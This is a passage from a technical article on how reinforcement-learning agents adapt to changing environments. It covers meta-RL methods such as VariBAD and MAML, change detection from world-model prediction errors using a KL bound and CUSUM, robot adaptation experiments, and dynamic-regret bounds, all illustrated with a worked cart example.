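- The encoder reads the history so far, τ_t, and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in m. Together these define the belief q(m|τ_t).
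- The decoder takes a value of m, a state and an action, and predicts the next state and reward.
- The policy chooses an action from the current state and the belief.

The encoder and decoder learn together by maximising, for each time t,

ELBO_t = E_{m∼q(m|τ_t)} [ log p(τ_{H⁺}|m) ] − KL( q(m|τ_t) ‖ q(m|τ_{t−1}) )

The first term is high when a value of m drawn from the belief lets the decoder predict the whole trajectory τ_{H⁺}, including the part after time t. This is possible during training because the trajectory is already on record, and it teaches the encoder to draw conclusions about states the agent has yet to visit. The second term charges a price for moving the belief away from where it was a step earlier. (At the start, the belief is a standard normal distribution.) The full objective adds these terms to the return:

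maximise E_{M∼p(M)} [ J + λ Σ_t ELBO_t ]

where λ sets their relative importance. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the policy separately from the encoder and decoder. Once training is over, the agent no longer needs the decoder and takes no more gradient steps. Without the decoder and its training objective, the method reduces to RL².

In the grid, VariBAD searched almost as efficiently as the Bayes-optimal agent, and from the third episode on it matched an agent that already knew the goal. Updating the belief at every step also helped in *MELD* (2020), which learns from camera images. Its agent found a hidden goal in 10 to 20 steps, while methods that commit to one guess for a whole episode needed several episodes.

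### MAML: a starting point for learning

The remaining method, model-agnostic meta-learning or MAML, came from Finn and colleagues in 2017. It adapts by changing the network's weights. The agent starts every task with the same weights θ, collects K trajectories and takes a gradient step:

φ = θ − α ∇_θ L_M(τ_θ)

Here L_M is the loss, the negative of the total reward averaged over the K trajectories, α is the step size and φ is the set of weights adapted to task M. This update is ordinary policy learning. What meta-training contributes is the choice of θ, which it makes by minimising the loss after the update:

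min_θ E_{M∼p(M)} [ L_M(τ_φ) ]

For example, suppose a policy has just one parameter, which sets how many steps before the deadline the cart sets off. The right value is 4 for a healthy motor and 8 for a worn one, and the loss is the squared error. With α = 0.25, one gradient step covers half the distance to the right value. Starting from 4, the updated policy has a loss of 0 with the healthy motor and 4 with the worn one, an average of 2. Starting from 6, it has a loss of 1 with either motor. The best starting point is therefore 6, although it is not the right value for either motor. In a large network, training can do more than find a midpoint, because it can find weights from which a small step changes the behaviour a great deal.

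Unlike J, MAML's objective counts only the return after the update. The initial policy benefits from collecting informative trajectories, but its return while collecting them does not count.

MAML can also be applied to a model of the dynamics. Aghapour and Ayanian (2020), in *Double Meta-Learning for Data Efficient Policy Optimization in Non-Stationary Environments*, used it to land a simulated spacecraft in winds that varied between landings. MAML applied to the policy took about 140 rounds of data to converge. Applied to the dynamics model, it took about 40, but the resulting controller performed poorly on harder landings. Their combined method trained both for 40 rounds, then trained the policy further inside the learned model. Returns dropped when training moved to the learned model and later recovered to nearly the level of the policy-only method.

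### Training on sequences of changing tasks

In all three methods as described so far, each task stays the same while the agent adapts to it. Al-Shedivat and colleagues extended MAML to an environment that keeps changing, which they treated as a chain of tasks, each depending on the one before. Their agent collects trajectories in task i, updates its weights, and receives its score in task i + 1:

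min_θ E [ Σ_i L_{i+1}(τ_φ) ], with φ = θ − α ∇_θ L_i(τ_θ)

Training therefore favours updates that prepare the agent for the next task, which may differ from those that best suit the task it has just experienced. This works only if experience in one task provides information about the next.

Three details made the method practical. The agent took several gradient steps (three in the experiments), and the step sizes were learned along with θ. Each update started from θ, because updating the adapted weights made training unstable. During training the agent could visit each task twice, before and after the update, but a real changing environment allows only one visit. In use, the agent therefore always acted with its adapted weights and corrected for this by weighting each old trajectory by π_θ(τ)/π_φ(τ), the ratio of its probability under the initial policy to its probability under the policy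 that produced it.

The first test used a simulated six-legged robot that had to move as fast as possible in one direction. Over seven episodes, two of its legs lost their strength in equal steps until they were paralysed. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of legs and tested on the other three. They compared their method with a policy that did not adapt, RL², and "tracking", in which an ordinary learning algorithm keeps running.

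In the first episode, the meta-learned policy did worse than the others, as one would expect from an objective that ignores performance before the update. It caught up after one or two episodes, and did much better than the others in the sixth and seventh, when the legs had almost or completely failed. Tracking did no better than not adapting at all, and sometimes worse, because a few episodes gave it too little data. The test robots lost different legs from the training robots, but on the same seven-episode schedule. The learned rule therefore carried over to new legs, but the experiment did not test sudden failures.

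The second test was a sumo contest between simulated robots of three body types. A robot won by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. When an opponent changes its behaviour, the dynamics change for the other robot, since the same push has a different result. The opponents had trained in advance by playing against themselves, and in each round the agent faced a later, stronger version. The agent had only three episodes per round to adapt, while the opponent had practised for 90 episodes between versions.

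In most pairings, the meta-learning agents raised their win rate within about 100 episodes, while the other agents often lost ground. But this advantage depended on data being scarce, and tracking became competitive when rounds had more than about 50 episodes. The meta-learned rule performed about the same however much data it had, because it could take only three steps from a fixed starting point.

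Al-Shedivat and colleagues also ran 1,000 matches among 105 agents, which differed in body, network, adaptation method and amount of training. Meta-learners had the highest skill ratings in every category. RL² did about as well as an ordinary recurrent policy, or slightly worse. In a final experiment, the team started with ten copies of each agent, then repeatedly removed the losers and copied the winners. After ten generations, meta-learners dominated the population.

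Differentiating through the method's update made training about ten times slower than for the other agents, and the update needs frequent rewards to compute a useful gradient. The method was still an important early demonstration because its agents practised on environments that changed, unlike those in most meta-training at the time. Aghapour and Ayanian, for instance, kept the wind constant throughout each training landing.

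### Why training on fixed tasks makes a belief rigid

Consider what a network learns from carts whose gain never changes during a task. The worn-motor example showed that a belief about a fixed gain becomes harder to move with every push. With the prior used there, the first push counts for a fifth of the estimate and the 101st for less than a hundredth. Genewein and colleagues use a formula with the same property for a coin of unknown bias. After n tosses with c heads, the predicted probability of heads is

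(c + ½)/(n + 1)

so the next toss moves the prediction by 1/(n + 2) of the difference between the outcome and the prediction.

Training rewards a network for copying this behaviour. After 100 pushes, the correct estimate for a fixed gain is more than twice as precise as one with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Wherever good timing depends on the gain, a network that forgets would earn less reward, and training would push it to give new evidence less weight. Forgetting would never help during training, because no motor in the training data wears out during a task.

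VariBAD's objective adds to the effect by penalizing every change in the belief and requiring a single m to explain the whole trajectory. When the task is fixed, an m that explains the past also explains the future, so relying on accumulated evidence works well for the encoder.

This argument is not quite enough to predict how a trained network would react to a change, because it covers only the best behaviour on the training tasks, and none of those include a gain that suddenly halves. Two networks that behave identically on every fixed gain could respond differently to the worn motor, and a network with poor long-term memory might recover quickly by accident.

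Genewein and colleagues trained networks on one pattern of jumps and tested them on another. Networks trained on one of the two patterns made almost the same errors as the exact algorithm that assumes that pattern, and networks trained on the other did slightly better than the exact algorithm for theirs. In learning the task, the networks had evidently also learned the assumption that jumps follow the training pattern. A network trained on streams with no jumps would presumably behave like the coin formula, but Genewein and colleagues did not train one.

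*DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in control problems, including a small grid where the reward moved from one goal to another during an episode. VariBAD found the first goal and stayed there after the reward had moved. The paper's method, also called DynaMITE-RL, modifies VariBAD in three ways. First, it predicts when a regime ends and learns how the hidden variable tends to change from one regime to the next. Second, it trains the decoder to reconstruct only the current regime instead of the whole trajectory. Third, it penalises beliefs that differ from the final belief in the same regime.

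SeCBAD, from *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022), detects when a new regime begins and bases its belief on data from the current regime.

| What changes during an episode | RL² | VariBAD | SeCBAD | DynaMITE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two goals pays, in a grid | 33.4 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| The target of a robot arm | −150.6 | −102.4 | −96.2 | −8.4 |
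| The target speed of a running robot | −513.2 | −363.5 | −323.5 | −146.0 |
| The target speed and the wind | −493.5 | −188.5 | −155.3 | −42.8 |

Liang and colleagues then varied how often the running robot's target speed changed in a 400-step episode. With no changes, DynaMITE-RL did slightly better than VariBAD. As changes became more frequent, VariBAD's returns fell sharply and DynaMITE-RL's fell much less, but the two did about equally well when the target changed at every step. When the researchers removed the part of DynaMITE-RL that carries the belief from one regime to the next, its performance dropped almost to VariBAD's level.

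All the agents in these tests had trained in the changing environments, so VariBAD's failure can't come from a lack of practice with change. Its assumption of a fixed task is the likelier cause. RL² had the worst returns on all the robot tasks, which is harder to explain because its objective doesn't assume a fixed task. In principle, it could have learned to follow the changes, as the recurrent networks of Genewein and colleagues did with sequences of zeros and ones. Learning a good adaptation rule from reward alone is apparently much harder than learning it from prediction, which weakens the case for relying on training alone.

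A similar problem appeared when Gospodinov and colleagues gave a Dreamer agent a learned belief about its task. The agent coped with some changes of target speed but failed when the target changed every 200 steps. They suspected that the belief updated too slowly, especially after large changes, and began to test a version that gives older transitions less weight. In that experiment, as in most of Liang and colleagues' tests, the reward changed but the physics did not. The belief is calculated the same way in both cases, but a direct test on the worn motor would compare two copies of one network, one trained on fixed gains and the other on gains that drop partway through.

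*Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (2021) warns that an inference network trained only with correct priors may produce a wrong belief after an abrupt change. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021) warns that a belief trained on one set of tasks is unlikely to represent unfamiliar tasks accurately.

### Long histories and fixed weights

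The idea behind RL² has since grown into a field called in-context reinforcement learning. The agent is usually a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and its input includes a long record of its states, actions and rewards, known as the context. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can adapt only through this record. In 2023, a DeepMind team trained its Adaptive Agent on 25 billion distinct tasks in a simulated 3D world. Genewein and colleagues write that it could adapt to new tasks within tens of seconds to a few hundred seconds of interaction.

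Other agents learn from recorded data. In algorithm distillation, a transformer trains on the complete learning histories of another reinforcement-learning program, from its first attempts to its final skill. The transformer learns to predict the next action in such a history, and so learns to continue the improvement. Hoppmann and Scholz note that large general-purpose models increasingly show such abilities without special meta-training.

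Run and Ding, in their July 2026 survey of the field, argue that changing environments undermine the field's usual assumption that more history is better. They define the value of an item in the context as how much including it improves the agent's current decisions. For the cart, records from before the wear have negative value because they make the motor look stronger than it is. They would become useful again after a repair, so the agent should not decide what to ignore by age alone.

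One danger they describe is "context inertia", in which a long history outweighs new evidence. Suppose an agent averages every push in its context. After 10 healthy pushes and 10 weak ones, it estimates the worn motor's gain at 0.75. After 100 healthy pushes and 10 weak ones, it estimates 0.95, even though it has the same evidence of wear. Run and Ding propose a similar test, which varies the length of the old history while holding the new evidence constant. Another danger is that the agent keeps imitating old trajectories because they earned high rewards at the time.

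A transformer doesn't have to average the pushes, because its context still contains each one. It can in principle attend to the last ten and ignore the rest, whereas a recurrent network may already have merged them into its hidden state. Whether a transformer does this depends on its training. Run and Ding's explanation matches the one for beliefs: if every history in the training data comes from a single unchanging task, old evidence is always reliable, so training doesn't teach the network when to discount it. Even a huge collection of varied tasks doesn't solve this problem if the task never changes within a history.

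Run and Ding recommend training histories that contain evidence from both before and after a change, in which the agent earns more only by acting on the evidence that still holds. Some histories should also return to an earlier regime, because an agent that has learned always to trust the latest evidence will be slow to recognise conditions it has met before. These recommendations rest more on argument than on experiments. Run and Ding also observe that standard tests wouldn't reveal a failure to adapt to such changes, because an agent can do well on new tasks, and do better with a longer context, without ever having faced a task that changed partway through.

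## Detecting change from a world model's prediction errors

A designer who follows Run and Ding's advice and trains an agent on histories that contain changes must first decide which changes to include. Similarly, in the hidden-parameter approach, someone has to supply the family of tasks before the agent can place a new one within it. But the agent may face changes that few designers would think to simulate, such as a strip of tape stuck to a cart's wheel or motor wires crossed by a repair crew.

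In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) argue that to prepare an agent for every change, a designer would have to sort all possible changes into categories and generate examples of each during training. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) accept that more varied training makes robots more robust, but expect every robot to meet an unforeseen situation eventually.

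Prediction errors can reveal changes that nobody has a name or a parameter for. Nobody can list every possible change, but a trained agent has a long record of normal operation. If it has also learned an accurate model of normal operation, many kinds of change will make that model's predictions worse. Suppose the crossed wires turn the cart's gain from 1.0 to −0.5. Each forward push then leaves the cart about 1.5 behind the predicted position, which is three standard deviations of the noise. The agent can detect an error that large without knowing that wires can be crossed. It can then relearn from new data, which will reflect the new dynamics, whatever they are.

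A simpler agent could detect change by waiting for its reward to fall. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that this may be too late to prevent harm, and that rewards are often rare. The cart receives its reward only at the end of a ten-step episode but can check a prediction after every push. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, 2024) adds that a drop in reward gives the agent little information about how to adapt.

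### How Dreamer predicts

The agents in this section are Dreamer agents or closely resemble them. In an earlier paper, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), Domberg and Schildbach write that researchers have used learned models in place of the real environment for decades, mostly on simple tasks. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber drew on advances in deep learning to train a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game. The first Dreamer followed in 2019. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which used the same settings for more than 150 tasks.

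Its world model keeps a memory h and a latent state z, a compact description of the current situation. At each step, three networks do the following:

- h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) updates the memory, using the previous memory, latent state and action.
- p(z_t|h_t) predicts the new latent state from the memory alone, before the agent uses the new observation.
- q(z_t|h_t, x_t) infers the latent state again, this time with the help of the observation x_t.

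Researchers call this design a recurrent state-space model. Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the observation, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode will continue.

The KL divergence between the inference and the prediction measures how much the observation surprised the model:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_z q(z) ln[ q(z)/p(z) ]

Suppose the cart's latent state records only which of 20 stretches of track the cart is on, each one unit long, and the cart begins a forward push in the middle of a stretch. For a healthy motor, a good model assigns a probability of 0.683 to the next stretch and 0.157 each to the current stretch and the one two ahead. Once the agent observes where the cart has stopped, q puts all its weight on that stretch, and the divergence is −ln p. This is 0.38 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) if the cart moved one stretch and 1.85 nats if it stayed on the same one. Averaged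 over many pushes, the divergence is 0.86 nats with the healthy motor and 1.26 nats with the worn motor and the old model.

During training, the dynamics loss pulls the prediction towards the inference:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ q(z_t|h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t|h_t) ])

A similar term with a tenth of the weight pulls the inference towards the prediction, which makes the latent states easier to predict. The floor of 1 nat turns both terms off when the divergence is below 1 nat. Without the floor, the model could make its latent states trivially predictable by leaving out most of the information in the observations. But if a fault raised the divergence from 0.2 to 0.8 nats, the loss would stay at 1, so a detector for small changes should use the divergence from before the floor is applied.

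Dreamer trains its policy on imagined experience. The policy and the world model start from situations in the replay buffer and generate sequences of actions, latent states and rewards, which is possible because p needs no observation. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps at a time, and a network called the critic estimates the return from later steps. The policy learns to choose actions that lead to high returns in these sequences. In the real environment, the policy picks each action without planning ahead.

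Training the policy in imagination saves much real experience, but errors in the model pass into the policy. If the cart's motor has worn and the model has not yet learned this, imagined pushes still move the cart by 1.0 on average. More training in imagination then only improves the policy for the motor as it was before the wear.

### A threshold that needs no tuning

An alarm needs a threshold, and whoever sets one has to guess how large the surprises will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues regard such a guess as a kind of advance knowledge about the changes, which their argument rules out. They derive the threshold from the world model itself, by comparing its predictions with those it makes when its memory is empty. Let h₀ be the empty memory. In normal operation, they expect that

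KL[ q(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h) ] ≤ KL[ q(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀) ] − KL[ q(z|h,x) ‖ q(z|h₀,x) ]

and the agent raises an alarm at any step where this fails.

The left side is the ordinary surprise, the divergence behind the dynamics loss. The right side measures how much the observation alone improves on p(z|h₀), the estimate made without memory or observation. Both estimates are compared with the model's best-informed inference, q(z|h,x). The estimate p(z|h₀) is usually far off, and the observation usually improves on it. In a well-trained model, memory should predict the latent state well enough to keep the surprise below this improvement. After a change, the surprise grows, and the right side may shrink because the model can no longer interpret the observation. If the observation alone gives a worse estimate than p(z|h₀), the right side is negative and the alarm goes off automatically, because the surprise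 is a KL divergence and cannot be negative.

For the cart, a blind guess gives each of the 20 stretches a probability of 1/20, and observing the position identifies the stretch without any memory. The right side is therefore ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, and the alarm goes off whenever the cart lands on a stretch to which the model gave less than a 1-in-20 chance. This requires the cart to slip back a stretch or jump at least three ahead, which happens about once in 370 pushes with a healthy motor and about once in 44 with the worn motor. The test needs no tuning, but it evaluates each step separately, so it is slow to detect a modest change that makes every step slightly surprising.

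Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the bound with DreamerV2, the previous version of the agent. They trained each agent in a normal environment, then changed the environment without updating the policy. They compared the bound with RIQN, an established detector that trains five prediction networks on a million normal transitions and adds up their errors over time. RIQN's thresholds need tuning, which the researchers did for each environment. They measured the delay in steps before the alarm, the rate of false alarms in the unchanged environment, and the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a changed case than to a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

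The simplest environment was MiniGrid, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. The bound responded immediately when the researchers reversed the agent's movements or teleported it to a random place, whereas RIQN took 2.3 and 6.3 steps, respectively. RIQN was slightly faster when lava appeared or the door vanished. However, its false-alarm rate was 52%, compared with 1% or less for the bound.

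In four Atari video games, the bound detected all 12 changes faster than RIQN, whose false-alarm rates ranged from 17% to 43%. In DeepMind Control, a set of simulated bodies that the agents watched through a camera, each method was faster on 12 of the 24 changes. RIQN's false-alarm rate averaged about 28% there and reached 68% on cartpole, and a detector that raises false alarms so often will appear fast even if it isn't responding to the change. The bound's rate was again 1% or less.

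| Change | Bound: delay | Bound: AUC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements reversed (MiniGrid) | ≤ 0.01 | 0.991 | 2.34 | 0.890 |
| One arm disabled (Atari Boxing) | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Gravity increasing (Atari Seaquest) | 45.8 | 0.949 | 157.3 | 0.390 |
| Much more friction (walker) | 5.93 | ≥ 0.99 | 13.6 | 0.722 |
| Much heavier pole (cartpole) | 49.2 | 0.774 | 5.75 | 0.890 |
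| Much more joint damping (four-legged robot) | 112.9 | 0.507 | 103.0 | 0.489 |

The bound worked best when a change immediately affected what the agent saw. It worked less well for some purely physical changes, which are more like motor wear. For changes to the four-legged robot's joint damping, neither method scored better than chance.

The bound also lacks a mathematical guarantee. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that KL divergence is not a distance metric, so the inequality can fail even when nothing has changed. Detection delay also depends on the type of world model. With a transformer-based model, delays in the Atari game Freeway rose from almost zero to between 3 and 13 steps.

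### Adding up small surprises

The statistician E. S. Page published a test in 1954 that suits small, persistent changes better, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM test. It first converts each reading into z, the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds its usual average. (This z is unrelated to the latent state.) Then it updates a running sum:

S ← max(0, S + z − k)

The alarm goes off when the sum S exceeds a threshold h (a different quantity from Dreamer's memory, which is also written h). The allowance k makes the sum fall when readings are normal, and taking the maximum with zero stops it from going negative.

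Yang uses k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 8. If every reading is two standard deviations too high, each adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the sum, which crosses the threshold at the sixth reading, when it reaches 9. A single outlier of five standard deviations adds only 4.5, and nine ordinary readings bring the sum back to zero.

Real readings vary, so the time to an alarm varies too. For independent readings with a normal distribution, a standard approximation to the average number of readings is

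N ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

where δ is the rise in standard deviations. With no rise, it gives about 19,000 readings between false alarms for Yang's settings. With a rise of two, it gives about 6 readings. The software company SAS publishes a table that allows a check for smaller thresholds. At h = 6, the table gives 2,553 readings with no rise and 4.68 with a rise of two, and the approximation gives 2,573 and 4.56.

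Suppose each reading for the worn motor is the amount by which a push falls short of the prediction. If wear raises this shortfall by one standard deviation, the test detects it after about 16 pushes on average. The bound took 44 and gave a false alarm every 370 pushes. To also detect a motor that has become too strong, the agent can run a second sum in the other direction, which halves the average time between false alarms to about 9,500 pushes.

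The test works less well on the cart's KL divergence, which does not record the direction of an error. The divergence is 1.85 nats whether the cart stays put or goes one stretch too far. The wear raises the average divergence by 0.40 nats, only about half the push-to-push standard deviation of 0.74, so k cancels nearly all of the rise. Averaging several pushes into each reading reduces the noise, but each reading then takes longer to collect.

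Yang found the surprise on single new transitions too weak and noisy to trigger the test reliably, and instead used the dynamics loss from training, read once every 100 frames, so six readings take 600 frames. In Yang's experiment with a simulated walking robot, gravity suddenly doubled, and the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in all three runs. There were no false alarms before the change, but in Yang's main experiments the period before the change lasted only about 40,000 frames, or 400 readings. If these runs were similar, the three together gave about 1,200 readings, too few to confirm a rate of one false alarm in 19,000. Yang also smooths the readings slightly, which makes them less independent than the calculation assumes.

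The dynamics loss also changes while the agent is still learning, so Yang compares each reading with the mean and standard deviation of 100 recent ones to keep ordinary learning from triggering the alarm. This moving baseline also hides slow changes in the environment, because its mean lags about 50 readings behind. If the loss rises by r standard deviations per reading, each reading is about 50r above the baseline, which exceeds k = 0.5 only if r is greater than 0.01. A slower rise doesn't accumulate, however large it eventually becomes. Noise can still set off the alarm by chance, about once in 740 readings when r is 0.005, but by then the loss has risen by almost four of its original standard deviations.

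This matters most for an agent that learns only after an alarm, because it will not adapt to a slow change that raises none. Yang's agent trains its world model continually, so the model can follow a slow change without an alarm. Liu similarly notes that very gradual change does not trigger a different detector, but that ordinary reinforcement learning copes well with such change.

Very frequent changes cause the opposite problem, because the agent may never settle into a normal state to serve as a baseline. Liu measured detection with the F1 score, which penalises both missed changes and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The score fell from 0.75 with two changes to 0.53 with nine. Liu attributes much of the difficulty to policies that had not finished adapting to one environment before the next one began.

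### A walker, a robot dog and a model car

Domberg and Schildbach built an agent that learns only after an alarm. They train a DreamerV3 agent until it stops improving and then let it run without further learning. At each step, the world model predicts the next 15 steps, and the agent later compares these predictions with what happened. For a measured quantity x, such as a joint angle, the error is

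e_t = (1/n) · Σ |x̂_{t+i} − x_{t+i}|, with i running from 1 to n = 15

where x̂ is the predicted value. The average of these errors over all measured quantities is the observation residual, and the same formula applied to the reward gives the reward residual. The agent keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of both. When either residual is more than three standard deviations from its mean, the agent starts training again.

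Under the same idealised assumptions as before, and counting only rises, the average number of readings before an alarm would be:

| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | Three-deviation rule | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 | about 19,000 |
| 1 | 44 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

The three-deviation rule is simple and catches large changes quickly, but it raises many more false alarms. The model car in one of the experiments takes 20 readings per second, so 741 readings take 37 seconds and 19,000 take 16 minutes. Neighbouring residuals share most of their 15 steps, so false alarms would come in clusters and less often. Domberg and Schildbach do not report a false-alarm rate.

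After an alarm, the robot keeps operating while it retrains its world model and policy on new data. To decide when to stop retraining, Domberg and Schildbach check whether several measures have settled together: the two residuals, the dynamics loss, the critic's error in predicting returns, and the advantage, which measures how much better the chosen actions turn out than the critic predicted. No single measure is enough. The policy can seem to have finished learning because the world model doesn't yet represent the harder situations, and when the policy starts to explore these, the model has more to learn.

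The first test used the simulated two-legged walker from DeepMind Control. At step 5,000, Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint to imitate a damaged actuator. The walker lost its balance, the reward fell and the reward residual rose. Within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, most measures were approaching their old values. Averaged over ten runs, the final reward was slightly lower than before because the walker still tripped occasionally. Some of the damage hardly affected its walk.

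The second test used a detailed simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The agent trained for 25 million steps to follow commands for walking speed and direction. The researchers then cut the maximum speed of all three actuators in the right hind leg to a third. The robot tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell. On average over nine runs, its gait became steady again after 5,000 steps, or four minutes, although the last run did not finish training until about 17,000 steps after the change. Domberg and Schildbach also show a failed run, in which the agent's measures never settled and it eventually gave up. A robot could use these measures to detect when it needs help.

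The third test took an agent trained in simulation for 10 million steps and moved it to a real one-tenth-scale car, which had to drive fast without hitting the walls of a track. The move was the first change, because the simulation did not match reality exactly. The observation residual jumped at once and the reward fell soon afterwards. The car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. After about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes of driving, its behaviour was stable. It then learned to drive faster, and later to take corners more tightly and steer more smoothly. About 40,000 steps after the move, its reward was close to the level in simulation and training stopped.

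The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car slipped and sometimes spun in corners, and its reward dropped by about 20%. Yet the observation residual barely changed, except that it became more variable. When Domberg and Schildbach examined each measured quantity separately, they found a clear peak in the error for the car's angular velocity, the speed at which it turns. Averaging across all the quantities had probably diluted this peak. If 20 quantities have equal errors and one error triples, the average rises by only 10%.

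The agent nevertheless entered a second round of training and learned to drive a little more slowly, which stopped the slipping. The reward residual may well have triggered this retraining. If so, it was useful to monitor both residuals, because an agent that monitored only the averaged observation residual could have kept spinning out of corners.

The agent took about 10,000 steps to adapt to the socks and about 40,000 to adapt to the move from simulation. From this, Domberg and Schildbach conclude that larger changes take proportionally longer, and they see no fundamental reason why the method could not adapt to any change, given enough time and a suitable learning algorithm. Two changes to one car are weak evidence for either claim. Domberg and Schildbach also aim to adapt to changes that may be gradual, but the changes in all three tests were sudden. They acknowledge that an agent of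 this kind has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, which rules the method out for many real robots unless something else keeps them safe.

### Missed changes, harmless changes and faulty sensors

A detector can miss a harmful change, as it did with the socks, because an average over many quantities can hide a large error in one of them. Tracking each quantity separately would have revealed the socks, but it would also have made false alarms more frequent. With 20 independent quantities and the three-deviation rule, the average time between false alarms falls from 741 readings to about 37. A moving baseline can also hide a change if it is slow, and so can the agent's own behaviour, as with the cart that never pushes backwards and whose motor weakens only in reverse.

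Detectors also flag harmless changes. When Zollicoffer and colleagues turned all the cars in Freeway black, the bound reacted at once, although the cars moved exactly as before. It reacted just as quickly in the submarine game Seaquest when the player received unlimited oxygen, which only makes the game easier. Surprise measures how wrong the model's predictions are, which can be quite different from how badly the policy performs. Domberg and Schildbach assume that the policy is uncertain in situations where the model's error is high. Zollicoffer and colleagues found little support for this in their own agents, whose surprise was only weakly related to the randomness of their policies' choices. An agent may therefore be confident after a change whether or not the change has made its choices wrong.

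Some alarms do not require a change in the environment. In one MiniGrid test, the agent had learned to walk from the left side of a door to a goal on the right, so it had almost never seen the back of the door. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal. The most common first alarm came when the agent turned around and saw the open door from the other side, a view that had been possible before the change. Judged by whether it flagged the disabled goal, the bound was 49% accurate. A world model learns what is normal only in the states its policy visits, and a policy that has become good at its task visits few states. When the researchers trained another agent from both sides of the door, the accuracy rose to 91%.

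Prediction errors also don't show whether the dynamics have changed or a sensor has failed. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use the same divergence as the earlier bound but treat a high value as a sign of corrupted observations. Their agent searches for the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise and ignores the others. If it has only one sensor and the observation looks too corrupted, it uses the world model's prediction instead. In simulated driving tests that always left at least one sensor intact, this helped agents keep their performance when up to five sensors failed.

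This would be the wrong response to a worn motor. The cart would reject its accurate position readings and keep relying on the old model, which places it at position 4 after seven pushes forward and three back, when it is really at 2. The opposite mistake is just as bad. If a faulty sensor registers only half of each movement and the cart relearns its dynamics from those readings, the cart will push twice as hard as it should and overshoot.

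Several sensors make the two cases easier to tell apart. If the model predicts the wheel counters correctly but not the camera's images, the camera is more likely to be at fault, since a weak motor should affect both. The cart has only a position sensor, but the agent could drive it from a known starting point to the end of the track and count the pushes. A motor at half strength needs about twice the usual number. If the sensor is at fault, the cart reaches the end after the usual number of pushes, but the sensor shows it only halfway there.

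## How fast any learner can follow a changing environment

After an agent detects a change, it performs badly until it learns the new dynamics. Theorists have calculated the minimum loss in performance for a learner that assumes almost nothing about its environment. That loss is large enough to explain why all three approaches assume something about what can change.

### Measuring the loss and the change

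The formula for dynamic regret adds up the agent's shortfall at each step:

R = Σ_t [ J_t(π*_t) − J_t(π_t) ]

Here J_t(π) is the expected return of policy π under the dynamics at time t, π_t is the agent's policy and π*_t is the best policy for those dynamics. An older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the single policy that would have done best over the whole run, which is too lenient when the environment changes. If someone reverses a cart's motor wires for half of its trips, any fixed rule about which way to push fails on half of them, so an agent could match the best fixed rule and still fail on half the trips.

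The usual measure of change is the variation budget V, the total amount by which the environment changes over T steps. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, applied it to bandits, which are reinforcement-learning problems with only one state. The agent repeatedly picks one of K options with unknown average rewards, and V adds up the largest change in any option's average from each step to the next. For changing dynamics, the corresponding sum is

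V = Σ_t max_{s,a} Σ_{s'} |p_{t+1}(s'|s,a) − p_t(s'|s,a)|

Dropping the cart's gain from 1.0 to 0.5 in one step uses 0.77 of the budget V (a single step can use at most 2). Spreading the same drop over 100 small steps uses 0.80. The two amounts are nearly equal, so a theorem about V covers both abrupt changes and gradual drift.

### The best window

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent learns only from its last W steps. Noise causes an error of about 1/√W, as it does in any average of W observations. The data are also partly out of date. The environment changes by V/T per step on average, so it changes by about VW/T over the length of the window. Adding the two errors and multiplying by T steps gives

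R ≈ T/√W + VW

The second term also holds when the change comes in jumps, because each jump distorts the window for W steps and then drops out of it. A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The two are equal when W = (T/V)^(2/3), which is also the best window apart from a constant factor. The regret is then, again ignoring constants,

R ≈ V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

For a run of a million steps, with all constants set to 1, this gives:

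| Total change V | Best window W | Regret | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

In an environment that never changes, good learners have a regret of about √T, or 1,000.

The loss per step is (V/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the rate of change. The loss falls to a tenth only if the environment changes a thousand times more slowly. If drift continues at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, so more practice does not reduce the loss per step.

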